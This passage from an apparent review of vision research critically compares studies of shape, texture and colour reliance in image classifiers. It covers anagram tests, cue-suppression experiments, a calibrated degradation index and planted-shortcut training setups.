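Seventy-two pairs are enough to establish the largest differences. Each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 are 54 points apart. Doshi and colleagues later generated 1,440 pairs and retested every network. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking is stable for images of this kind. The larger set was generated by the same method, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for photographs, or for chairs and cars.

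The style of the images is a more serious concern. They look like black paintings, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs has had less training on paintings than one trained on pictures from across the web. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with a low CSS can often name single anagram images. But a classifier that ignored arrangement entirely could name one image in every pair, so their reply doesn't rule out an effect of style. A useful control would be ordinary paintings of the same nine animals, generated with the same prompts but no second view. If the label-trained ViT recognised nearly all of those and still failed on the pairs, style could not be the main reason for its failures.

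Besides having a different training objective, SigLIP learned from a different and far larger collection of pictures than the label-trained ViT. It also answered by matching the images to written category prompts, while the ViT used its ImageNet outputs. The method of answering can't explain the whole gap, since EVA-CLIP reached the same 77.8% with an ImageNet classifier. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the best training objectives make a network's response to part of an image agree with the whole image or its caption. This is plausible, but testing it fairly would require training networks with different objectives on the same pictures.

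Their explanation also has to account for a conflicting result from Li and colleagues' test with scrambled images, in which masked autoencoders did best and DINOv2 did significantly worse. Doshi and colleagues found DINOv2 near the top and argue that reconstructing pixels, as in masked autoencoding, is not enough. Li and colleagues compared internal features, whereas in the anagram test networks had to name the object, so the masked autoencoders needed classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Li and colleagues had found that further training on labels lowers the scores of such networks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

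Suppressing texture alone can raise CSS if a network already has some sensitivity to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues claim that it cannot, which holds for a network with no such sensitivity. Suppose the earlier hypothetical classifier, with the score 3t + s and a positive score meaning "cat", sees a cat and elephant anagram whose pieces look slightly more like cat fur, so that t is 0.5 for both images. The scores are 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 for the cat and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for the elephant, so the classifier answers "cat" both times. If the weight on texture falls from 3 to 1, the scores become 1.5 and −0.5, and both answers are right, although the classifier's use of shape has not changed. A network can therefore represent the arrangement and still have a low CSS because local cues outweigh it.

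A high CSS has a similar limit, because a network can classify every anagram correctly without needing arrangement to recognise the photographs on which researchers usually test it. If the pieces favour neither animal, t is 0 and the original classifier classifies both correctly, because shape is the only remaining cue. The same classifier can recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat from texture alone.

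## Removing one cue and measuring the loss of accuracy

A cue suppression test measures how much a classifier relies on a cue in ordinary photographs. The experimenter weakens that cue, leaves the others as intact as possible, and measures how far accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues thought the cue-conflict images mixed texture with too many other cues, and they presented a suppression test at NeurIPS 2025. They concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend mainly on local shape. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues used different alterations, compared them at strengths estimated to do equal damage, and concluded that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape.

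### Shuffling, filtering and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape with patch shuffle, which cuts a photograph into a grid of squares and shuffles them randomly. On a 224-pixel image, a 3×3 grid (grid 3) gives nine squares about 75 pixels wide, and a 6×6 grid (grid 6) gives 36 squares about 37 pixels wide. They call the 3×3 shuffle global shape suppression and the 6×6 shuffle local shape suppression. A 75-pixel square can hold a whole head, while the 6×6 grid cuts through heads, wheels and handles.

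To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour. Suppose four adjacent pixels have brightness 10, 14, 12 and 200, with an edge before the last one. A filter that counted only similar neighbours would turn the first three into 12 and leave the 200 unchanged. Plain averaging over all four would give 59 everywhere and erase the edge. The bilateral filter removes much of the fine surface detail but keeps most strong contours. To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

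Each cue also had an alternative operation. For shape, this was patch rotation, which turns every square in place. For texture, it was Gaussian blur, which weights neighbouring pixels by distance alone. For colour, it was randomly swapping the red, green and blue channels.

Burgert and colleagues checked the shape and texture operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used four measures, each scaled so that the unaltered photograph scores 1:

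- **Local variance:** the average variance of brightness within windows 11 pixels wide, which falls when fine detail disappears.
- **High-frequency energy:** the share of the image's energy that a Fourier transform assigns to fine detail.
- **Edge similarity:** the similarity between maps of edge strength before and after the alteration.
- **Gradient correlation:** the correlation between the brightness changes at each position before and after the alteration.

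Local variance and high-frequency energy stand for texture, and the other two stand for shape.

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patch shuffle, grid 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Patch rotation, grid 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

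The scores show that each operation mainly affects the intended cue, but the perfect texture scores for shuffling are too high. Seams add sharp edges, which should raise high-frequency energy, but the formula caps the score at 1. An 11-pixel window is also too small to detect damage to coarser patterns, such as a giraffe's patches, which the seams cut apart.

The shape measures have the opposite weakness, because they compare images position by position. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, both shape measures fell substantially, although the object was just as recognisable. In a row of four brightness changes, for example, moving the only edge one step, from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), gives a correlation of −0.33 between the two rows, even though the edge is the same.

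### What people and networks retained

The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw one randomly chosen version of every photograph, either the original or one of the four altered versions (two shuffles, the filter and greyscale), so about four people judged each version. Each trial had the same brief exposure and noise mask as the earlier laboratory studies. As an attention check every 100 trials, Burgert and colleagues told participants to click a category other than the one they were about to see, and discarded results when someone failed.

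The table shows the retained accuracy for each operation, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% retains 50%. On the originals, people were correct 96.9% of the time, a standard ResNet-50 95.4% and CLIP 93.6%.

| | Shuffle, grid 3 | Shuffle, grid 6 | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
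| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a modern CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues base their conclusion on the row for the standard ResNet-50. The network lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and slightly less when the coarse shuffle disrupted the overall form. It lost nearly three quarters when the fine shuffle broke up the parts, although the surface pattern inside each square remained. A classifier that depended mainly on surface patterns should have lost more accuracy with the filter than with the fine shuffle.

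The 0.5 probability threshold for a correct answer somewhat exaggerates the networks' losses. When each network's most probable category was taken as its answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 retained 36.1% at grid 6 and ConvNeXtV2 retained 74.8%, close to the human 76.3%. Shuffling was still the most harmful operation by a wide margin.

### What modern training changes

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the gap between 27.6% and 61.8% at grid 6 must come from training. Burgert and colleagues point to stronger data augmentation, more regularisation and longer training. Their list of training settings suggests CutMix as a more specific candidate. This form of augmentation pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label between the two categories. The four CNNs in the study trained with CutMix retained 44% to 65% at grid 6, compared with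 22% to 42% for the four trained without it.

CutMix could make networks used to straight seams inside a picture, in which case the gain would be weak evidence about shape. It could also teach them to recognise an object from whichever parts remain. A control experiment supports the second explanation. Burgert and colleagues took two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled image and laid them over the intact photograph, which adds the grid lines but leaves the squares in place. On an 8×8 grid, the lines alone lowered retained accuracy by 46 points for the standard ResNet-50 and 45 for the modern version. Full shuffling lowered it by 93 and 66 points, respectively. The modern network was hardly better at ignoring the seams on this grid, but it coped better with displaced content. Since the eight CNNs differ in much besides CutMix, its role remains a hypothesis.

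### Whether the loss comes from local shape

The same control shows that the seams themselves do considerable damage. Burgert and colleagues conclude correctly that the grid lines can't explain the whole effect, but for the standard ResNet-50 at grid 8 they account for about half of it. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of vision-language models, builds this kind of correction into its definition of reliance:

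reliance = error after a misleading edit − error after a matched harmless edit.

One test compares a misleading edit, which pastes the name of an absent object onto a photograph, with a harmless edit, which pastes the name of an object that is present. If a model is wrong 40% of the time after the misleading edit and 10% after the harmless one, its reliance on written words is 30 points. A similar subtraction for patch shuffle reduces the standard ResNet-50's accuracy loss at grid 8 from 93 points to 47, and the modern version's loss on a 4×4 grid from 16 points to 3. The subtraction is only approximate because the grid lines also interrupt some contours, which removes a little shape information.

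The fine shuffle also destroys global shape, at least as thoroughly as the coarse one does. Burgert and colleagues attribute the extra loss to local shape because the coarse shuffle did so little harm. This assumes that the loss from removing both kinds of shape is the sum of the losses from removing each alone. A network that can recognise a dog from either its head or its outline would still succeed after the coarse shuffle, which leaves the head intact, but fail after the fine one, which destroys both. The coarse shuffle would then wrongly suggest that the network makes no use of outlines. Patch rotation separates local from global shape better because every square stays in place, which preserves the object's rough layout. In tests on several sets of photographs, it gave much the same results as shuffling, which supports the emphasis on local shape.

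Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, where there were too few. This selection favoured ResNet-50, because a photograph that a network classifies very confidently probably contains several strong cues, so removing one does little harm.

Results for all 1,000 ImageNet categories fit this suspicion. After bilateral filtering, the average category retained 62% of its accuracy, compared with 79.5% in the main experiment. After the fine shuffle, it retained 24%, compared with 27.6%. The loss from weaker texture nearly doubled, while the loss from shuffling hardly changed. The larger set of categories must explain some of this, because telling dog breeds apart depends more on the coat than telling a dog from a car does. Shuffling still did more harm than filtering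 in 88% of the categories. Zebras, corn and stone walls, which all have conspicuous repeating patterns, were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape.

The filter also leaves much of the texture in place. About half of the original local variance and high-frequency energy remained after filtering, so 79.5% is not the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without texture. The shape measures fell to about a fifth or less of their original values after the fine shuffle, but this doesn't prove that shuffling was the stronger intervention, because the two kinds of measure have no common scale. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression only reduces a cue and that their operations can leave artefacts.

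Further tests suppressed two cues together, so that a network could not use the second when the first was gone. Networks pretrained on ImageNet retained the most accuracy when only shape was left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. Suppressing two cues answers the objection that redundant cues hide reliance, but the tests used the same operations as before, with the same unequal strengths.

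### Why people lost less than the networks

A larger loss of accuracy does not always mean greater reliance on the removed cue. People followed shape overwhelmingly in the cue-conflict tests, and scrambling the parts of a silhouette badly impaired their recognition. Yet people lost 24% of their accuracy under the fine shuffle, while ResNet-50 lost 72%, and at grid 3 people lost only 3.5%. If these losses measured reliance, people would depend on local shape much less than the network does, and less on global shape too.

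More plausibly, people used shape but tolerated its disruption. Someone who sees an ear in one square and a paw in another can infer a cat, even if the squares are in the wrong order. A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean either that the observer doesn't use the cue or that the observer can still extract it from a damaged image. CLIP (75.8%) and people (76.3%) tolerate shuffling about equally well, but they may not use shape in similar ways.

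Researchers also interpret the same outcome differently. *The Shape of Events* reports that its event-trained classifiers lost accuracy more sharply than an ordinary network as the shuffled squares became smaller, and presents this as evidence of their higher shape bias. In the comparison by Burgert and colleagues, a network that loses accuracy sharply under the fine shuffle counts as less like people. Both readings are possible because the loss depends on how much an observer relies on a cue and on how well it copes with damage to that cue.

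### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests in other fields, which is impossible with the existing cue-conflict images because those contain only everyday objects. They used ResNet-50 throughout, with separate training for five medical collections and five collections of high-resolution aerial and satellite images. The collections differ in how easy guessing is, so for these comparisons they rescaled the scores:

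relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With ten categories, guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% has a relative accuracy of (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

Networks for ordinary photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling. The medical networks lost less from it and depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Removing texture moderately reduced their accuracy on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin lesions and retinas. The satellite networks were the most sensitive to texture and also lost accuracy in greyscale. This makes sense for categories such as farmland and residential areas, which have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

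These results are good evidence that the same architecture can come to depend on different cues. Earlier training also affects how much a network depends on each cue. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, the loss of accuracy from weaker texture or colour was up to 20% smaller in some cases, and the loss from shuffling was up to 7% larger.

The medical averages are less reliable because some of the networks performed poorly even before a cue was removed, with an average accuracy per category of only 54% for skin lesions and 44% for retinas. A small loss in such a network may mean only that it had learned little from the cue. Comparisons between fields also assume that an operation removes a similar amount of information in each. A filter 12 pixels wide hardly affects the outline of a cat that fills the frame, but it could blend a row of small houses into the ground around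 them.

### Comparing operations at equal damage

Jiang and colleagues' main criticism is that if one operation destroys far more category information than the other, a network that depends equally on both cues will seem to depend more on the cue that was damaged more. No level of blurring naturally corresponds to a level of shuffling, so the experimenter needs an independent scale to compare them.

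Their scale is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much an operation blurs the boundaries between categories. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Describe every unaltered photograph by a long list of wavelet features, which record how much detail of each size and orientation occurs at each place and in each colour channel.
2. Compress these lists to at most 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
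3. Find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories, using linear discriminant analysis.
4. Apply exactly the same transformations to the altered photographs.
5. Compare how well the categories separate before and after the alteration.

Separation is the ratio J = S_B / S_W. The between-category scatter S_B adds up the squared distances of the category averages from the overall average, counting each category once per image. The within-category scatter S_W adds up the squared distances of the individual images from their own category's average. J is therefore high when each category forms a tight cluster far from the others. The index is

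SDI = 1 − J_condition / J_clean.

Suppose the unaltered photographs have a between-category scatter of 20 and a within-category scatter of 10, so that J is 2.0. If blurring lowers only the between-category scatter, to 12, J falls to 1.2 and the SDI is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. To compare shape with texture, the experimenter looks for a shape distortion that also has an SDI of 0.4. If a network retains 60% of its accuracy after the blur and 75% after the distortion, then by the calibrated test it relies more on texture than on shape.

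Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs using the same selection procedure and tested five ImageNet-trained CNNs at many strengths of each operation. All five retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion wherever the SDI ranges overlapped. On this evidence, the networks depended more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 conclusion.

### How much of the reversal comes from the calibration

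Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the way of comparing them. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which weakens contours along with texture, and patch shuffle with grid distortion, which smoothly stretches and compresses the image. Their reasons for dropping the shuffle are sound, since it creates seams and mixes pieces of the object with the background. But grid distortion leaves contours continuous, and a distorted cat still has its ears next to its head.

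Their results at one representative setting of each operation, before any matching by SDI, already look very different from those of 2025:

| CNN | Accuracy retained after blur | Accuracy retained after distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur even without calibration, so most of the reversal probably comes from the new operations. Calibration changed the order only for EfficientNet.

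The shape measures were low in both studies. At this setting, grid distortion had an edge similarity of 0.22 and a gradient correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.21 and 0.15 for the fine shuffle. But ResNet-50 retained 72% of its accuracy after distortion in one study and 28% after shuffling in the other. The networks and scoring may not have been identical, but a gap this large suggests that the two operations remove different things, even though Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both describe their operation as suppressing shape. Calculating the SDI of the original shuffle and bilateral filter would show the effect of calibration alone.

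The SDI also depends on its handcrafted features. A wavelet feature records where in the image a detail occurs, so moving an ear changes the features even when the ear remains recognisable. Grid distortion moves details, while blur weakens them in place. If the SDI overestimates how much useful information movement removes, a distortion with an SDI of 0.4 removes less of it than a blur with the same score, and networks will retain more accuracy after the distortion regardless of which cue they use. The five-pixel shift that revealed the weakness of the earlier shape measures would also be a simple test of the SDI.

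Overfitting could also inflate the SDI. Discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate these 800 photographs, and with up to 512 numbers per photograph, those directions can reflect many accidental differences unrelated to the categories. J for the unaltered photographs is calculated from the same 800, so it is likely to be too high. An alteration could then raise the SDI just by disturbing those accidental differences. Measuring J on new, unaltered photographs would show how large this effect is. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but changing the formula does not by itself test the choice of features or images. They state that their conclusions hold only for these operations, models, photographs and features.

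Their objection to the earlier comparison holds even if their index is imperfect. The 2025 results show that ResNet-50 is much more vulnerable to a fine shuffle than to a moderate bilateral filter, but they can't show that it relies more on shape than on texture in general. The 2026 results, which use blur and smooth distortion, have the same limit.

### Predicting brain responses from altered images

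Jiang and colleagues also compared the five CNNs with five vision transformers, including Swin, DeiT3 and a CLIP model. At the representative settings, the transformers retained 84% of their accuracy on average after either blur or distortion, while the CNNs retained 68% after blur and 72% after distortion. In the comparison matched by SDI, the transformers had an advantage over most of the range under blur, but mainly at high damage under distortion. Some of the transformers were pretrained differently, so the advantage can't be attributed to architecture alone.

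They then used brain recordings to test whether the transformers' internal features were also more stable. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. For each person and each point on the cortex, they trained a linear model to predict the response to an unaltered photograph from a network's features. Keeping the linear model's weights fixed, they gave the network blurred or distorted versions of other photographs and compared the new predictions with the brain's response to the originals.

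The score is the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by the noise ceiling, which is the share of variance that a perfect model could explain given the noise in the recordings. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a noise ceiling of 0.72 give a score of 0.36/0.72 = 0.5. If blurring lowers the correlation to 0.3, the score falls to 0.09/0.72 = 0.125. Both operations lowered scores for both families, but less for the transformers across the visual regions examined.

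The participants never saw the altered photographs, so the test measures how stable the networks' features are, not how similar they are to human vision. Blurring a photograph would probably change the brain's response too. An accurate model of the brain should then change its prediction, which would lower its score on this test.

### Training on images reduced to one cue

Training a new classifier on the altered images is another way to find out how much information an alteration leaves. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) did this for a different task, training a ResNet-50 to identify which image generator had produced a picture. Both the training and test images were patch-shuffled. Accuracy was 99.43% with squares 32 pixels wide and 92.49% with squares 8 pixels wide. Because the classifier had trained on shuffled images, unfamiliar seams could not reduce its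 accuracy, which gives a lower limit on the information that remained. Applied to object photographs, this method could replace the handcrafted features in a calibration like the SDI.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, had already trained networks on images reduced to a single cue. Instead of weakening one cue, they tried to remove everything except one. They first separated the object from its background and then made three images from it:

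- The shape image shows only the object's estimated depth at each point, so it contains the outline and the solid form but no surface pattern or colour.
- The texture image combines four randomly chosen greyscale squares, each at least 99% inside the object.
- The colour image keeps the distribution of colours but scrambles the Fourier phases, which destroys the positions of edges.

In one study, researchers assembled three sets of ImageNet categories that they expected people to recognise mainly by shape (12 categories, including vehicles), texture (14) or colour (17). For each set, they trained one ResNet-18 per cue, using images reduced to that cue. They also showed the reduced images to 109 people, who completed 3,270 trials in total and could look at two ordinary photographs of every category while choosing.

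| Categories chosen for | Observer | Shape image | Texture image | Colour image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Networks | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| Shape | People | 90.0% | 49.0% | 16.8% |
| Texture | Networks | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| Texture | People | 33.1% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| Colour | Networks | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Colour | People | 32.3% | 19.7% | 46.5% |

Ge and colleagues describe the two sets of results as quite similar because people and networks both did best with the cue for which the categories were chosen. The choice of categories partly explains this agreement, since the researchers picked ones that seemed to depend on that cue. But accuracy differed greatly: networks identified 84% of the shape-based categories from four patches of surface, while people identified 49%. People did equally well only with the shape images in that set.

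Training accounts for much of this gap. Each network had learned from about 800 reduced images per category, whereas people had to interpret an unfamiliar kind of picture with the help of two ordinary photographs. The networks' scores therefore work best as estimates of how much usable information each cue contains. They also show how redundant the cues are, since networks identified most of the vehicles and other shape-based objects from shape, texture or colour alone. A network trained on whole photographs could reach high accuracy through any of these cues, and scores from networks trained on only one cue can't show which it would learn to use.

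## Models trained on images whose cues are known

Nobody knows exactly which cues predict the labels in ImageNet, or how well each one does. A test of a finished network can therefore show which cue it uses, but not why it learned that one. Some experimenters avoid this problem by adding two cues to the training images, each of which predicts the label. They then test the trained network on images that contain only one of the cues or in which the two disagree. Both cues were available throughout training, so the test shows which one the network learned to use.

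*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) gives the accuracy to expect on four kinds of test image from learners who could classify an object by its shape or by another feature, such as colour. These four kinds are enough to separate the main possibilities for which features a learner uses. When the two features indicate different categories, the shape's category counts as correct.

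| What the learner uses | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Other feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Other feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

As with the stars and moons, an ordinary test set cannot separate the first three learners.

### Planted shortcuts

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. The network classified new coloured digits with 99.9% accuracy but ordinary ones with only 38.4%. The same architecture reached 99.6% on ordinary digits when trained on them, so it could learn their shapes but learned less about them when colour was enough to identify the digit.

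They did the same with texture, giving each of 200 categories of small photographs its own artistic style. A ten-layer ResNet reached 88.0% accuracy on new stylised images but only 0.5% on ordinary photographs, the same as guessing. Stylized-ImageNet uses almost the same image processing but pushed networks towards shape, because it gives each picture a random style that doesn't predict the label. The 0.5% probably exaggerates how much the ResNet neglected shape, however, because it had never trained on an unstylised photograph.

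A planted cue can also be very small or nearly invisible. Dagaev and colleagues trained networks on pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their local shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one category and blue for the other. Their global shortcut was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each category. Each shortcut appeared in only 30% of the training images, so the networks had to use the objects themselves to classify the rest. Yet accuracy was very high when the shortcut matched the category and low when the experimenters put it on images of the opposite category.

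Dagaev and colleagues suspected that the networks learned these shortcuts because the shortcuts were simple. They tested this with a network too weak to learn much else, which had one convolutional layer with four small filters. When training the full network, they weighted each image by 1 − p, where p was the probability that the weak network assigned to the correct label. An image with p = 0.98 therefore had a weight of 0.02, while one with p = 0.60 had a weight of 0.40, twenty times as much.

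This weighting made the full network about equally accurate with matching, misleading and absent shortcuts. Weights from a second full-sized network helped much less. Dagaev and colleagues also used the weights to predict which images contained a shortcut. Predictions from the weak network's weights were about 91% accurate. Those from the full-sized network's were about 70% accurate, about the same as always answering "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none. The method requires a network that is weak enough, and it helped less when the two categories were easy to tell apart, possibly because the weak network could also learn something about the objects.

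### Gratings on squares and dots on circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) applied the design to shape and texture. Each image was 28 pixels wide and showed either a square filled with a grating or a circle filled with dots. The objects varied in size and position so that location could not serve as a third cue. Either shape or texture was enough to classify all 5,000 training images. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch, without data augmentation: a CNN, a ViT, a sparse CNN that limits how many activations are in use, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

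Every network was close to perfect when the cues agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified the images by texture. Accuracy was also consistently higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the single-cue tests both indicated reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues, by contrast, had suppressed cues in photographs and concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

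Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. On this account, small receptive fields favour local detail, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. But an MLP has neither small receptive fields nor pooling, and Kayyam reports the same advantage for texture across the architectures compared. Kayyam also notes that an MLP has no built-in spatial bias, so any reliance on texture must come from the data. If these data can produce a texture bias in an MLP, a CNN's texture bias on the same data is weak evidence that convolution is the cause.

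The ViT's result is less clear, because cutting an image into patches gives a ViT some local bias too. The sparse CNN did better than the ordinary CNN on the conflict and shape-only images, which supports Kayyam's view that architecture affects the choice of cue. This result also counts against the idea that convolution determines that choice, since the sparse network is still convolutional. The sparse CNN's advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing).

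Shape may also have been a harder cue than texture. A square and a circle, each 12 pixels wide, differ only at the corners, about 31 of the square's 144 pixels, whereas the grating and the dots differ across the whole object. The texture-only images were easier still because the texture filled the entire picture. A test with coarser shapes and fainter textures would show whether the preference persists when texture is the harder cue.

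The task also does not require global shape, because a single corner is enough to tell a square from a circle. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most evidence of shape bias in networks to local fragments of contour, and the same objection applies here.

### Predictive value and ease of extraction

Kayyam accepts that networks prefer cues that are easy to extract. Two earlier studies had measured this preference by separately varying a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

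Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer MLP on 32-digit binary strings. The first half carried an easy cue that a weighted sum could detect. The second half carried a hard cue based on "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum can compute this, so the network has to combine inputs in a hidden layer.

The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples. The network still relied on the easy cue when that cue matched the label in only 80%, although using the hard cue alone would have been more accurate. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have been too few for the network to learn the hard cue well. That would still be an effect of availability, but the network might rely less on the easy cue if it had more data.

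Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of simple objects with controlled shape, texture and colour. When two of these cues each predicted the label perfectly, linear classifiers could decode colour from the trained network's activations more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so the cue that was easiest to decode before training became the dominant one.

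This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolution always favours texture, because both networks are convolutional. It doesn't rule out a texture preference in the networks' answers, since Hermann and Lampinen measured what the activations contained. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, training could make shape harder to decode from the activations than it had been before training.

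Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turned both quantities into numbers. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the core cue. The predictivity of cue i is the probability that the sign of its value matches the label:

ρ_i = Pr(y = sign(z_i)).

The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

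where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Amplifying a cue makes it more available without changing its predictivity, because multiplying z_s by 64 does not change its sign.

In one of the main cases Hermann and colleagues tested, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, the core cue had a predictivity of 0.90, and the shortcut's amplification was 64 times as large. The values of the two cues, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue, had a correlation of 0.6 within each category. The best possible classifier for these settings uses the score 0.27 z_s + 0.66 z_c, up to a common factor, so it gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Amplification should not affect this classifier, which can divide the shortcut's weight by 64 to compensate. The trained networks relied on the shortcut more than this classifier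 does, and Hermann and colleagues call the excess reliance shortcut bias.

Shortcut bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero, was enough to introduce the bias. The multilayer perceptron with ReLUs has no convolution, so a preference for the more available cue does not depend on convolution.

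Hermann and colleagues also derived that a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product α_i μ_i, where μ_i is the average of z_i when the label is +1. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other cue's. This threshold is only an illustration, because the derivation assumes that the values hardly vary within a category, in which case both cues would be right almost every time, not 85% or 90% of the time.

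In images, a cue's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object's colour, even when the smaller object's colour was more predictive. This supports the objection that texture has an unfair advantage when it covers the whole background of a conflict image. Hermann and colleagues also cite Tartaglini, Vong and Lake's redesigned conflict test, in which pretrained networks chose shape more often as the background texture faded.

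### Changing how often texture matches the label

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied only the predictivity of texture. They used p for the probability that an image's texture belongs to the same category as its object. With K equally common categories, texture then carries

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

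bits of information about the label. With ten categories, this is 0 bits at p = 0.1, 1.72 at p = 0.75 and 3.32 at p = 1. A texture that is right three quarters of the time therefore provides only about half the information needed to identify the category.

In one experiment, Park and colleagues filled the strokes of handwritten digits with textures. They trained a small CNN and a small attention-based network at different values of p, then trained them for one more epoch (a full pass through the training set) on images in which texture strongly predicted the digit. The table shows the networks' answers on images where the texture and digit conflicted.

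| Network | Early p | Answers matching the digit | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.25 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| CNN | 0.75 | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| CNN | 1.00 | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Attention-based | 0.25 | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Attention-based | 1.00 | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Making texture less predictive changed the CNN's behaviour even though its architecture stayed the same. Architecture also mattered, as the attention-based network used the digit much more often than the CNN after the same training. This advantage did not appear in a simpler task with four shapes and four textures. When the cues conflicted, a small CNN gave the correct shape in 5.6% of cases and a small ViT in 3.8%, although both had high accuracy when the cues agreed. Training the CNN first on random textures raised its shape accuracy in conflicts to 81.2%.

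The networks continued to rely on a degraded texture if it still predicted the label, so lowering image quality did not have the same effect.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the reliability of texture matters more late in training than early, although the researchers emphasise the early stage. They trained a small CNN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added texture. At p = 0.1, when object and texture conflicted, the networks' answers matched the object in 30.5% of cases and the texture in 6.8%. After one epoch of training on images in which texture was a strong shortcut, 4.7% matched the object and 82.7% the texture. After 48 epochs, every answer followed texture, whatever the early training had been. Park and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the shortcut unreliable throughout training.

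### People and networks learning the same new objects

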